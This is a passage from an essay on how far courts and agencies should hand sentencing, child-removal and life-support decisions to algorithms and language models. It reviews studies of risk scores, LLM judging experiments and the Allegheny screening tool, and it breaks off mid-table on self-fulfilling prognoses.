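The strongest evidence for machine predictions comes from bail, where the judge has to forecast behaviour instead of choosing a punishment. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases in New York. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that cases reached strict and lenient judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

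In these simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime, which mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on dangerous people.

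Gains of that size haven't appeared when real judges receive risk scores. Virginia gave judges scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommended that those with low scores avoid prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but that neither public safety nor the incarceration rate detectably improved. In an earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

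The results were disappointing partly because judges kept sparing young offenders from prison despite their higher risk. The Washington Informer reported that the judges were probably treating youth as mitigation, as judges have long done, rather than misjudging the risk. Danny's being 20 raises his predicted risk but also makes him less to blame. His age is therefore a reason for both a longer sentence and a shorter one, and a better prediction can't settle which reason should prevail.

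Some of the judges' other departures from the recommendations are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia tended to give Black offenders longer sentences than the recommendations implied. They also report that following the recommendations strictly would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending.

Newer field studies have found similarly modest effects. In the Dane County experiment, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the scores followed the recommendation about 70% of the time but made no fewer errors. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that some improved on an algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges were more likely to jail people facing violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges often jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which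 predicted little. Automation bias doesn't seem to have been the main problem in these courts, since judges often overruled the tools.

The scores are also only moderately accurate. If we compare one offender who went on to reoffend with one who didn't, the reoffender has the higher score between 57% and 75% of the time in the larger studies of sentencing tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, compared with 50% by chance.

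### Testing sympathy

A risk score isn't based on whether a defendant is sorry, but a language model can process the defendant's letter to the victim. Several experiments have tested whether a model's decision changes when the defendant is more sympathetic.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether an earlier decision favoured the defendant and whether he came across as sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had expected it to matter more than sympathy. The rates at which judges upheld the convictions of the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants differed by 45 percent, yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in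 Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that when 91 law students took part in the same experiment, the law influenced them but sympathy didn't.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, like the students, followed the precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. They then told it to take sympathy into account, and in another attempt asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

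Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested whether a model treats rules and standards differently. It reused an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law governed a car accident. Some judges had to apply a rule that chose the state where the accident happened, and others a standard that chose the state with the most significant connection to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. Newer models, including GPT-5, gave the expected legal answer every time under both the rule and the standard. But Posner and Saran counted any other answer as an error, and acknowledged that judges who depart from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the freedom it gives them.

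Studies of other models in 2026 have found the same rigidity. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced legal rules against justice in the individual case. When told to follow the law or to do justice, the models largely ignored the other. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat more flexible, but they were still far more rigid than the people.

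However, sympathy can still affect a model's judgments. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. It found this effect stronger in models than in humans, although some other biases were weaker. A model could therefore give Danny's grief no weight and still sentence him more harshly because his victim seemed blameless.

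### Better than the judges, or missing something?

On one reading, GPT-4o did the job properly and the federal judges didn't. Whether a man helped to commit war crimes doesn't depend on how likeable he is, and judges who let his likeability affect their decision but wrote about precedent concealed what had influenced them. Kieffaber (2025) argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute as written, can't consistently object to a machine that does that.

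The opposite reading is that experienced judges, unlike students and machines, have learned when applying the law strictly produces an unjust result. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

The first reading is more convincing for the war crimes case, because the question there was guilt and the defendant's appeal to sympathy was legally irrelevant. The experiment gives no evidence that sympathy improved the judges' decisions. The effect may not be general, since it comes from 31 judges, and Klerman and Spamann found no sign of it among 61.

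But we can learn little about sentencing from the experiment, because the guideline directs judges to consider remorse, so a model that follows the law should count it. Katz and Zamir's result is more worrying for Danny. His judge has to apply the guideline and do justice to him at the same time, and the models switched between these aims depending on their instructions. Whoever wrote the instructions would largely decide how lenient sentences were across the country.

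*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) asked 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to choose sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average, and the researchers concluded that models could sentence more accurately than people.

Being close to the average is a weak test of accuracy, though. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years in the same case. Their average is 6, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gave 8 years would differ from it by only 2, so it would count as more accurate than the judges even though every sentence was two years above the average. A model could also pass the test while ignoring every unusual fact about the offender.

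### Courts that use machines to sentence

Chinese courts have tried to make more of the sentence calculable. National sentencing guidelines from 2021 tell judges to set a baseline term and adjust it by percentages. Voluntary surrender can reduce the term by up to 40%, as can compensating the victim and obtaining forgiveness. If the baseline is 50 months and the judge allows 20% for surrender and 30% for compensation, the term becomes 50 × (1 − 0.5) = 25 months. The judge can then adjust the result by up to 20%. This leaves less room for inconsistency than the English list of factors, but an offender with money can earn the reduction for compensation more easily than an equally sorry offender without it.

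Software can do the arithmetic of sentencing, find similar cases and suggest a term. Some Chinese courts have also used systems that warn when a draft sentence is far from past ones. *Automating Fairness?* (2021), by Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues, describes how Chinese courts were using data analysis to standardise decisions and monitor judges. It cautions that the data were incomplete, the algorithms were often untested, and judges' authority was at risk.

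In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court ruled that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, that its output is only for reference, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. Formally, the machine only informs or recommends. But a judge whose superiors can see the system's warnings has a reason to conform to its recommendations even when an offender's circumstances are exceptional.

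In 2020, the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing a system that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in 2022 that judges had followed its recommendation in about a third of cases. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave heavier ones to deter crime. American federal judges who use AI mostly use it for other tasks, such as legal research (30%) and reviewing documents (15.5%), according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

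### Consistency and mercy

Human sentencing is inconsistent enough to make these systems attractive. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those whose dice came up 3 gave her about five months on average, and those whose dice came up 9 gave her about eight, a difference caused by the dice rather than by mercy.

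Some of what people call mercy is justice applied carefully. If Danny was immature and in shock, he was less to blame, so he deserves a shorter sentence. In principle, a machine could learn to recognise this.

Mercy in the strict sense means punishing someone less than they deserve, which puzzled the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, he argued that a creditor may forgive a debt because the money is his, but a judge acts for the public and has no debt of her own to forgive. If she has a good reason for a lighter sentence, the reason seems to be one of justice rather than mercy, and without a good reason she is treating other offenders unfairly.

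Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's claim that mercy can't be automated is easier to accept in this strict sense. A program could shorten one sentence in 20 at random, or follow a rule that shortens the sentence of everyone with a dying child, but in neither case would anyone have considered this particular man and chosen to spare him.

That doesn't prove that courts should show mercy. Judges may spare the offenders they find easiest to like, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges favour women and people from their own group. A machine that never showed mercy would at least treat likeable and unlikeable offenders the same.

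The best reason to keep some mercy in sentencing is that an exception made for one person can show a gap in the rules. The Sentencing Council added a difficult or deprived background to its general list of mitigating factors only in 2024, although judges had long been reducing sentences for that reason. A system that kept every sentence close to past ones would have made that change less likely. Judges should therefore state openly why they have given an unusually lenient sentence, so that the next offender in the same position can rely on the reason and the prosecution can appeal if the reason is bad.

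### Whether an offender is owed a person

Even a machine that sentenced consistently and recognised every mitigating fact could not blame Danny when it gave him 28 months, and it could never be in his position. Blame matters here because punishment differs from other penalties in expressing condemnation, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965). A £100 fine for theft and a £100 parking charge cost the same, but only the fine condemns the person for doing wrong.

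In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether law made by AI would have the same authority as human law even if the AI reproduced legal reasoning perfectly. He treats this as a different kind of problem from bias or secrecy, which we can at least imagine solving.

A defender of machine sentencing could reply that Parliament condemned robbery by making it a crime, so the machine only works out the consequences. That is a good reply for small, standard penalties. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows an automatic conviction and fixed penalty for certain minor offences that can't lead to prison, if the defendant pleads guilty online and agrees to the procedure. Someone caught fishing without a licence probably loses little if no judge considers his background.

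Parliament hasn't decided how much Danny's grief should count, so the reply doesn't work in his case. Several different terms would be lawful, and whoever chooses between them should have to defend the choice to him and to an appeal court. Posner takes a similar view of close cases. The University of Chicago Law School reported from his lecture that if a case could go either way, he would rather have a person than a language model flip the coin, "so we can argue about it".

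### Placing the sentence

| Part of the decision | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalties for minor offences, with a guilty plea and real consent | Machine decides with appeal to a human |
| Looking up the starting point and calculating the guilty-plea reduction | Machine recommends and human decides |
| Choosing the offence category | Machine informs |
| Estimating risk, to plan supervision or find alternatives to prison | Machine informs |
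| Comparing the proposed sentence with similar cases | Machine informs |
| Deciding whether remorse is genuine, and what trauma or provocation is worth | Human alone |
| Showing mercy | Human alone |

A prison sentence as a whole belongs on the second step, where a machine informs the judge's decision. The judge should settle on a provisional term before seeing how other judges sentenced similar offenders, and then either change it or explain why it differs. Court managers shouldn't use those comparisons to discipline individual judges. Any risk score should be open to examination by the defence, tested on the local population, and kept out of the calculation of how much punishment the offender deserves.

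## Removing a child from its parents

A court can take a child away from a parent who has committed no crime. If another family then adopts the child, the loss is usually permanent. Vos and Lord Reed both used disputes over children as examples of decisions that people would not trust to a machine. But a judge decides on removal only after several other people have made decisions about the family, and some child protection agencies have used machines in the earliest of these decisions for ten years.

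### From a phone call to a court order

Suppose a nursery worker calls a child protection hotline about Leo, who is four. He often arrives hungry, and he says he was alone in the flat at night. His mother, Tara, is 23 and spent part of her childhood in foster care. Up to five decisions may follow:

1. A screener decides whether anyone should visit the family.
2. An investigator talks to Tara, Leo and people who know them, then decides whether the report is true and what help the family needs.
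3. If Leo is in immediate danger, officials or the police may remove him before a full hearing.
4. A judge decides whether he should live somewhere else, and on what terms.
5. Social workers and courts decide how often Tara can see him and whether he can go home.

Agencies have mostly used prediction tools for the first decision. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that American agencies receive about four million calls a year and that staff have only minutes to decide which families to visit. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites an American Civil Liberties Union survey which found that 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare by 2021.

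### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how staff use it. For Leo, the steps would be:

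1. State staff classify the report. The county must investigate every report of abuse, as state law defines it, so the score affects only the others, which mostly allege neglect. Leo's report is one of these.
2. The screener reads the report and checks the county's records on the family. These cover earlier contact with child protection, public benefits, the criminal justice system and behavioural health services.
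3. She runs the tool, which combines hundreds of these facts in a statistical formula. It estimates how likely Leo is to enter foster care if the county investigates.
4. The tool converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each number covers about a twentieth of cases, so 20 means that the estimate is among the highest 5%. If a report concerns several children, the screener sees the highest score.
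5. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate. In the version that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, this applied when the foster care score was 18 or more. A supervisor can override the default.

On the five-step scale, the tool informs the screener about most families and recommends an investigation for those with the highest scores.

A score of 20 doesn't mean that removal is likely. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, children with the top score on a similar tool had a 48% chance of removal within two years, and those with a score of 15 had a 14% chance. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 35% for the top score in Douglas County, also in Colorado.

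Allegheny County gives two different accounts of what its tool predicts. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes the outcome as a later foster care placement, while the county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as "harm within two years". The two outcomes can differ, since a child can suffer for years without being removed, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home. If officials once removed children too readily from poor families, a tool that accurately predicts placements will give poor families high scores.

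### What screeners did with wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a fault caused the tool to read some facts about families as zero, so screeners saw some incorrect scores. No agency could ethically have introduced such errors on purpose to test screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and checked whether screeners had noticed the errors.

Screeners often resisted the tool's mistaken scores. They sent an investigator in 66% of the cases that the tool marked for investigation by default, and in 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and in around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low,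 compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real problems.

The screeners could still see the original records and the details of the call, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely. As experienced staff leave, the county may lose the people most likely to notice another fault.

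### Race and disability

Over half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the scores alone. After the county supplied corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison.

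| Children whose reports led to an investigation | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The first analysis had also found a much larger gap for the tool alone, 20 points against 9 for the screeners using it. But while the tool alone had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners in that analysis, it was 2 points less accurate with the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell which was better.

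Interviews suggest how screeners narrowed the racial gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a screener who thought a prison record from ten years earlier was irrelevant to what was happening in the family now.

The county called the comparison hypothetical because staff can always override the tool. That fairly defends the county's own practice, but anyone considering letting such a tool decide alone needs to know what would happen without the staff.

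Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before screeners started using the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, and it narrowed the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Two of the study's three researchers helped build the tool. Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a much smaller change over a shorter period. Neither study suggests that screeners treated Black families worse with the tool than before.

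*The Devil Is in the Details* (2023), by researchers from the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians, objected that the tool's developers had made policy choices that looked like technical ones, such as which records to use and how to group the scores. The tool's inputs included whether someone had ever been in jail or used public mental health services. A parent can't change that history, however well she now looks after her children. Public records also contain more about poor parents, since wealthier ones can pay for private treatment.

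Critics also worried that the tool could penalise parents with disabilities. The county replied that such parents may need additional support. That would be a good answer if a high score led only to an offer of help, but it can lead to an investigation, which may end in the child's removal.

On 31 October 2026, the county's website still listed the tool as in use. The county said there that the tool supports professional judgment and doesn't replace it, and that an independent ethical review had found it appropriate. *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an investigation by the advocacy group Project Milk Carton, reported that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination, open since 2022, had published no findings by July. It also reported that the federal government was offering US$6 million for state, territorial and tribal agencies to try predictive tools.

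### Whether a score protects children

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They could see a score for some families, chosen at random, but not for the others. The score mostly summarised the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, which was read aloud to the team first.

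The researchers then counted later hospital visits of kinds associated with abuse or neglect. For every 100 children, there were about 17 admissions involving injuries without the tool and 13 with it, a fall of 21%. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool, a difference that chance would produce just under 5% of the time. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. The results are encouraging, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

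Teams that saw the scores didn't investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from searching through old records, so they could discuss what had changed in the family. They also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the scores alone would have. They detected no effect on removals, but the trial was too small to rule out even a large one.

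Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of Douglas County teams discussing 207 reports, some with a score and some without. They found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. The workers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and when they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past. These findings fit the idea that a score helps mainly by changing what people discuss, but they could also mean that many teams hardly use the score.

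### The limits of prediction

Suppose hotlines receive reports about 1,000 families, and in 50 of them a child faces serious harm. A tool correctly classifies 80% of those 50 families and 80% of the other 950.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child faces serious harm | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Child does not | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flags, or 17%, are correct, because safe families far outnumber unsafe ones. Even if the tool were right about 95% of each group, only half of its flags would be correct.

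Whether 17% is good enough depends on what the agency does with the flagged families. If it can't visit all 1,000 families, visiting the 230 flagged ones is a good use of its staff, because it reaches 40 of the 50 children in danger. If it removed a child from every flagged family, it would break up 190 families where no child was in danger and still miss ten children.

Real tools have sometimes done much worse. Project Milk Carton describes a Los Angeles pilot, completed in 2014, that correctly flagged 171 of the highest-risk cases but also raised 3,829 false alarms, so about 4% of its flags were right. Los Angeles abandoned that tool and later adopted a different one after a more successful pilot. An Illinois tool rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, but it did not flag as high-risk some children whose deaths made the news. The state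 stopped using it in December 2017.

Two studies from 2020 found that prediction was difficult even for skilled teams. In one, What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, built models with four local authorities to predict what would happen in individual cases. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of the children they flagged were not at risk. None of the models met the standard the researchers had set in advance.

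In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included school grades and eviction, but not abuse. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and were hardly better than a simple model that used four facts.

Newer tools do somewhat better on an easier task. In the same kind of paired comparison used for the sentencing tools, the Colorado tool gave the higher score to the child who later entered foster care 76% of the time, compared with 72% for an earlier version of Allegheny's. A language model might find more in caseworkers' notes. But what happens to a child also depends on later events, and no file could show that Tara will lose her job in March or that her sister will move in to help.

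Even a perfect forecast of harm at home wouldn't show that Leo would be better off elsewhere. In *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007), the economist Joseph Doyle studied Illinois children whose cases were so close that placement depended on which investigator they happened to get. Those who stayed at home tended to do better later. Max Gross and Jason Baron used a similar method in Michigan and found that foster care improved children's safety and schoolwork. The effect of removal therefore seems to depend on the place and the quality of care, neither of which a risk score measures.

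### What the court has to decide

Suppose an investigator finds that Tara leaves Leo alone because she cleans offices at night and can't afford childcare. An English judge would first ask whether Leo is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm because of the care he receives. In *Re H* (1996), the House of Lords defined "likely" as a real possibility that the court can't sensibly ignore, even if it is below 50%. A 48% chance of harm might be more than enough to meet that definition, but the Lords also required the court to base the possibility on proved facts. Tara's childhood in foster care, though a fact, doesn't prove anything about how she looks after Leo.

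Even if the danger is proven, the judge still has to decide whether removal is necessary or whether something less drastic would keep Leo safe. Under Article 8 of the European Convention, a state may interfere with family life only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The European Court has held that a better home elsewhere isn't enough to justify removing a child. If a grandmother could stay with Leo at night, or the council could pay for childcare, removing him would probably be disproportionate. The Allegheny score estimates how likely a removal is, not whether one is necessary.

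Article 8 also gives parents a right to take part in the process. In *Strand Lobben v Norway* (2019), the authorities had placed a baby in foster care soon after his birth and, three years later, let his foster parents adopt him against his mother's wishes. The European Court found, by 13 votes to four, that the way the authorities had reached their decision breached Article 8, but it did not say that the boy should have gone home. The authorities had relied on old expert reports and allowed so few visits that they provided little evidence of the mother's ability to care for him. They had also not properly examined how her life had changed since she married and had a second child.

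A score built from a parent's history could easily repeat that mistake, because it would change little even if she had changed a lot. Tara might not even know the score existed. Project Milk Carton reports that New York City doesn't tell families or their lawyers about its model. According to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, the model uses 279 variables, including the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and whether a parent suffered abuse as a child. The city's agency says its algorithms only prioritise cases for staff to review.

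A language model could read Tara's evidence and suggest childcare, so the limits of a fixed score don't permanently rule out every machine. But someone must still decide how much danger a child should face to stay with his mother. People disagree about that, and nobody can see how Leo would have fared in the other home. As with Danny's sentence, whoever decides should have to defend the decision to the family and to an appeal court. Some parents might prefer a machine, as Vos came to accept, but Leo is too young to agree to one.

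### When people get it wrong

People make these decisions inconsistently. In 2017, Philadelphia removed 8.5 of every 1,000 children from their homes, three times New York's rate and four times Chicago's, according to Philadelphia City Council's *Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia* (2022). Differences in poverty may explain part of the gap, but the committee saw no evidence that Philadelphia's children were safer. It thought so many removals left caseworkers less time to find the few children in real danger. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior screeners in Allegheny County were far more likely than newer ones to order an investigation in similar cases.

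Misjudging a report about a child can be fatal. Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* reported in November 2026 that dozens of children in the state had died or nearly died after officials decided not to investigate earlier reports about them. In England, relatives and friends of 16-month-old Star Hobson had raised concerns with social services five times before her mother's partner murdered her in 2020. Grimon and Mills calculate that most Californian children with a first confirmed case of abuse or neglect had an earlier report about them that nobody investigated.

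FREOPP (2026), an American think tank, uses such histories to argue for tools that reveal patterns in old records. The argument is strong for screening, because a tired screener can overlook a fourth report about the same child, while a computer can reliably count the reports. But many families reported several times never seriously harm a child, so a pattern that looks obvious after a death may have been common among families where nobody died.

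Inconsistency is also a reason to examine removals more closely, but an agency can do that without letting a machine make the decisions. It could compare removal rates between offices, allowing for the kinds of case each handles, and ask senior staff to re-examine a sample of files from the offices whose rates differ most. This would expose an office that removes children too readily, and the agency would not have to give Tara a score.

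### Placing each decision

| Part of the decision | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|
| Sending an investigator | Machine recommends and human decides |
| Closing a report without a visit | Machine informs |
| Gathering records for the investigator | Machine informs |
| Removing a child in an emergency | Human alone |
| Preparing a chronology for the court | Machine informs |
| Deciding whether a court should remove the child | Human alone |
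| Reminding staff that a review of contact or return is due | Machine informs |
| Deciding on contact, return or adoption | Human alone |

A machine can recommend a visit more safely than it can recommend closing a report. An investigator who visits can discover that the recommendation was wrong, but nobody may check on a family whose report is closed. An unnecessary visit still does some harm, so the agency should publish how often the machine's recommendations to visit prove right and whether they fall disproportionately on particular groups.

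Investigators and judges shouldn't see the score. In Colorado, investigators didn't have access to the tool, so they had to judge what they found in the home. If investigators and the judge saw Tara's score, the same old records could count against her at every stage as if they were new evidence.

The decision to remove a child belongs on the first step, where a human decides alone. The judge may use a machine-made chronology to navigate a long file, provided both sides can check it against the documents, but the machine should give her no prediction or recommendation about whether the child should go home.

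## Withdrawing life support

Doctors who wrongly switch off a ventilator can't undo their mistake, whereas a court that wrongly takes a child from his mother can sometimes send him home. Vos put the decision to withdraw life support at the far end of his spectrum too.

Doctors and families have to judge what will happen to the patient if treatment continues, what this patient would want, and whether continuing is in the patient's interests. Researchers are building systems to help with the first two questions, but even good answers to both may not settle the third.

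### The English test

David James, a professional musician aged about 68, went into hospital in May 2012 with a problem that doctors soon solved. But he caught an infection, and over the next few months he had a stroke and a cardiac arrest, became dependent on a ventilator, and lost the ability to make decisions about his treatment. He still kissed his wife when she leaned towards him, and he smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper.

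The hospital asked the Court of Protection, which decides for people who lack the capacity to decide for themselves, to approve withholding three treatments if the patient got worse. The treatments were drugs for dangerously low blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). His doctors all agreed, but his family disagreed because he had survived every infection so far and had been determined to beat an earlier cancer.

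The case reached the UK Supreme Court as *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). The court started from a strong presumption that it is in a person's interests to stay alive. Whoever decides must then:

- consider the patient's welfare in the widest sense, including social and psychological welfare;
- consider what the treatment involves and how likely it is to work;
- try to see the choice as this patient would;
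- consult the people who care for the patient.

The Court of Appeal had asked what a reasonable patient would think, and the Supreme Court said this was wrong. A treatment can be worthwhile without curing anything if it returns the patient to a life he himself would value.

Lady Hale (2013) explained in her judgment that the question is whether giving the treatment is in the patient's interests, not whether dying is. If the treatment isn't in his interests, doctors can't lawfully continue it. The same test therefore applies to stopping a treatment and to never starting it.

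One independent specialist had at first advised against even the treatment James was already receiving, because James would never work as a musician again. The specialist later withdrew that opinion, but the trial judge no longer felt able to rely on him. If the designers of a model defined a good outcome as a return to independent living, the model would repeat the specialist's mistake with every patient.

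The trial judge refused the hospital's request in early December. By the appeal hearing on 21 December, James was much worse, and the Court of Appeal granted the request. He died ten days later. The Supreme Court thought the judge had been entitled to refuse the request and the Court of Appeal had been right to grant it, because the evidence had changed in the two weeks or so between the decisions.

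### When a court is needed

Most decisions to withdraw life support never reach a judge. Mr Y suffered severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest in 2017, and his doctors and family agreed that artificial feeding was no longer in his interests. In *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), the Supreme Court held that they didn't need a court's permission to stop it. Bevan Brittan's summary, *An NHS Trust and others (Respondents) v Y* (2018), notes that doctors must still follow the Mental Capacity Act and professional guidance. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court confirms that no need to go to court before treatment*, the ruling also settled that doctors should go to court over other life-sustaining treatments if the decision is finely balanced, medical opinions differ, or someone close to the patient disagrees.

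Agreement between doctors and family takes the place of a judge's review. If both relied on the same faulty forecast, they may agree for a bad reason, and no one else has to examine the case.

In *Lambert v France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered the right to life under Article 2 of the Convention. Vincent Lambert had suffered severe brain damage in a road accident in 2008 and left no written instructions. His wife said he wouldn't have wanted to live in that condition, but his parents wanted treatment to continue. His doctor decided to stop artificial feeding and hydration, and France's highest administrative court found the decision lawful.

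The European Court held, by 12 votes to five, that stopping treatment would not breach Article 2. European countries disagree about withdrawing treatment, so the court gave each some freedom to set its own rules. It checked that French law provided a proper framework, that the doctor had taken account of Lambert's earlier wishes and the views of those close to him, and that they could go to court if they had doubts. The family's dispute continued for another four years, until Lambert died in July 2019.

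The European Court also let each state choose who makes the final decision. It had approved a careful process in which a doctor consulted colleagues and the family, and nobody had asked it about a process without a doctor. The ruling therefore does not clearly support a government that argues it could choose a machine.

### Forecasting death and recovery

Models can rank patients by risk fairly well. Chen, Justice and Allen (2025), in *Prediction of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Outcomes for Arrest in Surgical Settings*, studied 6,405 cardiac arrests around the time of surgery, using only information available before the operation. When a patient who died was paired with one who survived, as in the test used for the sentencing tools, their best model gave the higher risk to the patient who died 80% of the time. APACHE IV, a widely used American score for intensive care patients in general,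 did so 88% of the time when its developers tested it in 2006.

These figures are good enough to help a surgeon discuss CPR with a patient before an operation, or to help a hospital check whether more of its patients die than expected. They help much less in deciding whether to stop treating one person, because about one in ten patients with an accurately predicted 90% risk of death will live.

After a cardiac arrest, doctors mostly want to know whether a patient in a coma will recover useful brain function. In a 2023 international competition, the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, teams predicted this from brain-wave recordings and clinical data. The organisers scored each model on the share of poor outcomes it identified while wrongly predicting a poor outcome for no more than 5% of the patients who did well. Three days after the arrest, the best model identified about 79% of poor outcomes.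 Among 400 patients who would recover, a 5% error rate would mean 20 wrong predictions of a poor outcome. European guidelines advise doctors to wait at least three days and to look for agreement between different kinds of test.

James's condition changed from week to week, so a single forecast would soon have been out of date. *ICare-DT* (2026) proposes a "digital twin" of an intensive care patient, a model that updates its forecast every hour as new data arrive. The paper warns that such a model can seem to improve because of the new data when it hasn't. Forecasts made later in a hospital stay are closer to the events they predict, so they can be more accurate even if the model uses none of the new data. Human digital twins have also had little testing. *ICare-DT* cites a review of 149 studies of them, in which only two mentioned verifying and validating the model and measuring its uncertainty.

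The twin is also meant to forecast how the patient would respond to a different treatment. This prediction is closer to what James's doctors needed to know, because a forecast based on what usually happens to similar patients also reflects the decisions their doctors usually made.

### When a forecast causes the death it predicts

Suppose 100 people are in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If doctors kept treating all of them, 58 would die and 42 would recover. A model predicts that 60 will die, so doctors stop treating those 60 and continue treating the other 40.

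| | Treatment continues for everyone | Doctors stop treating the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to die, and died | 48 | 60 |
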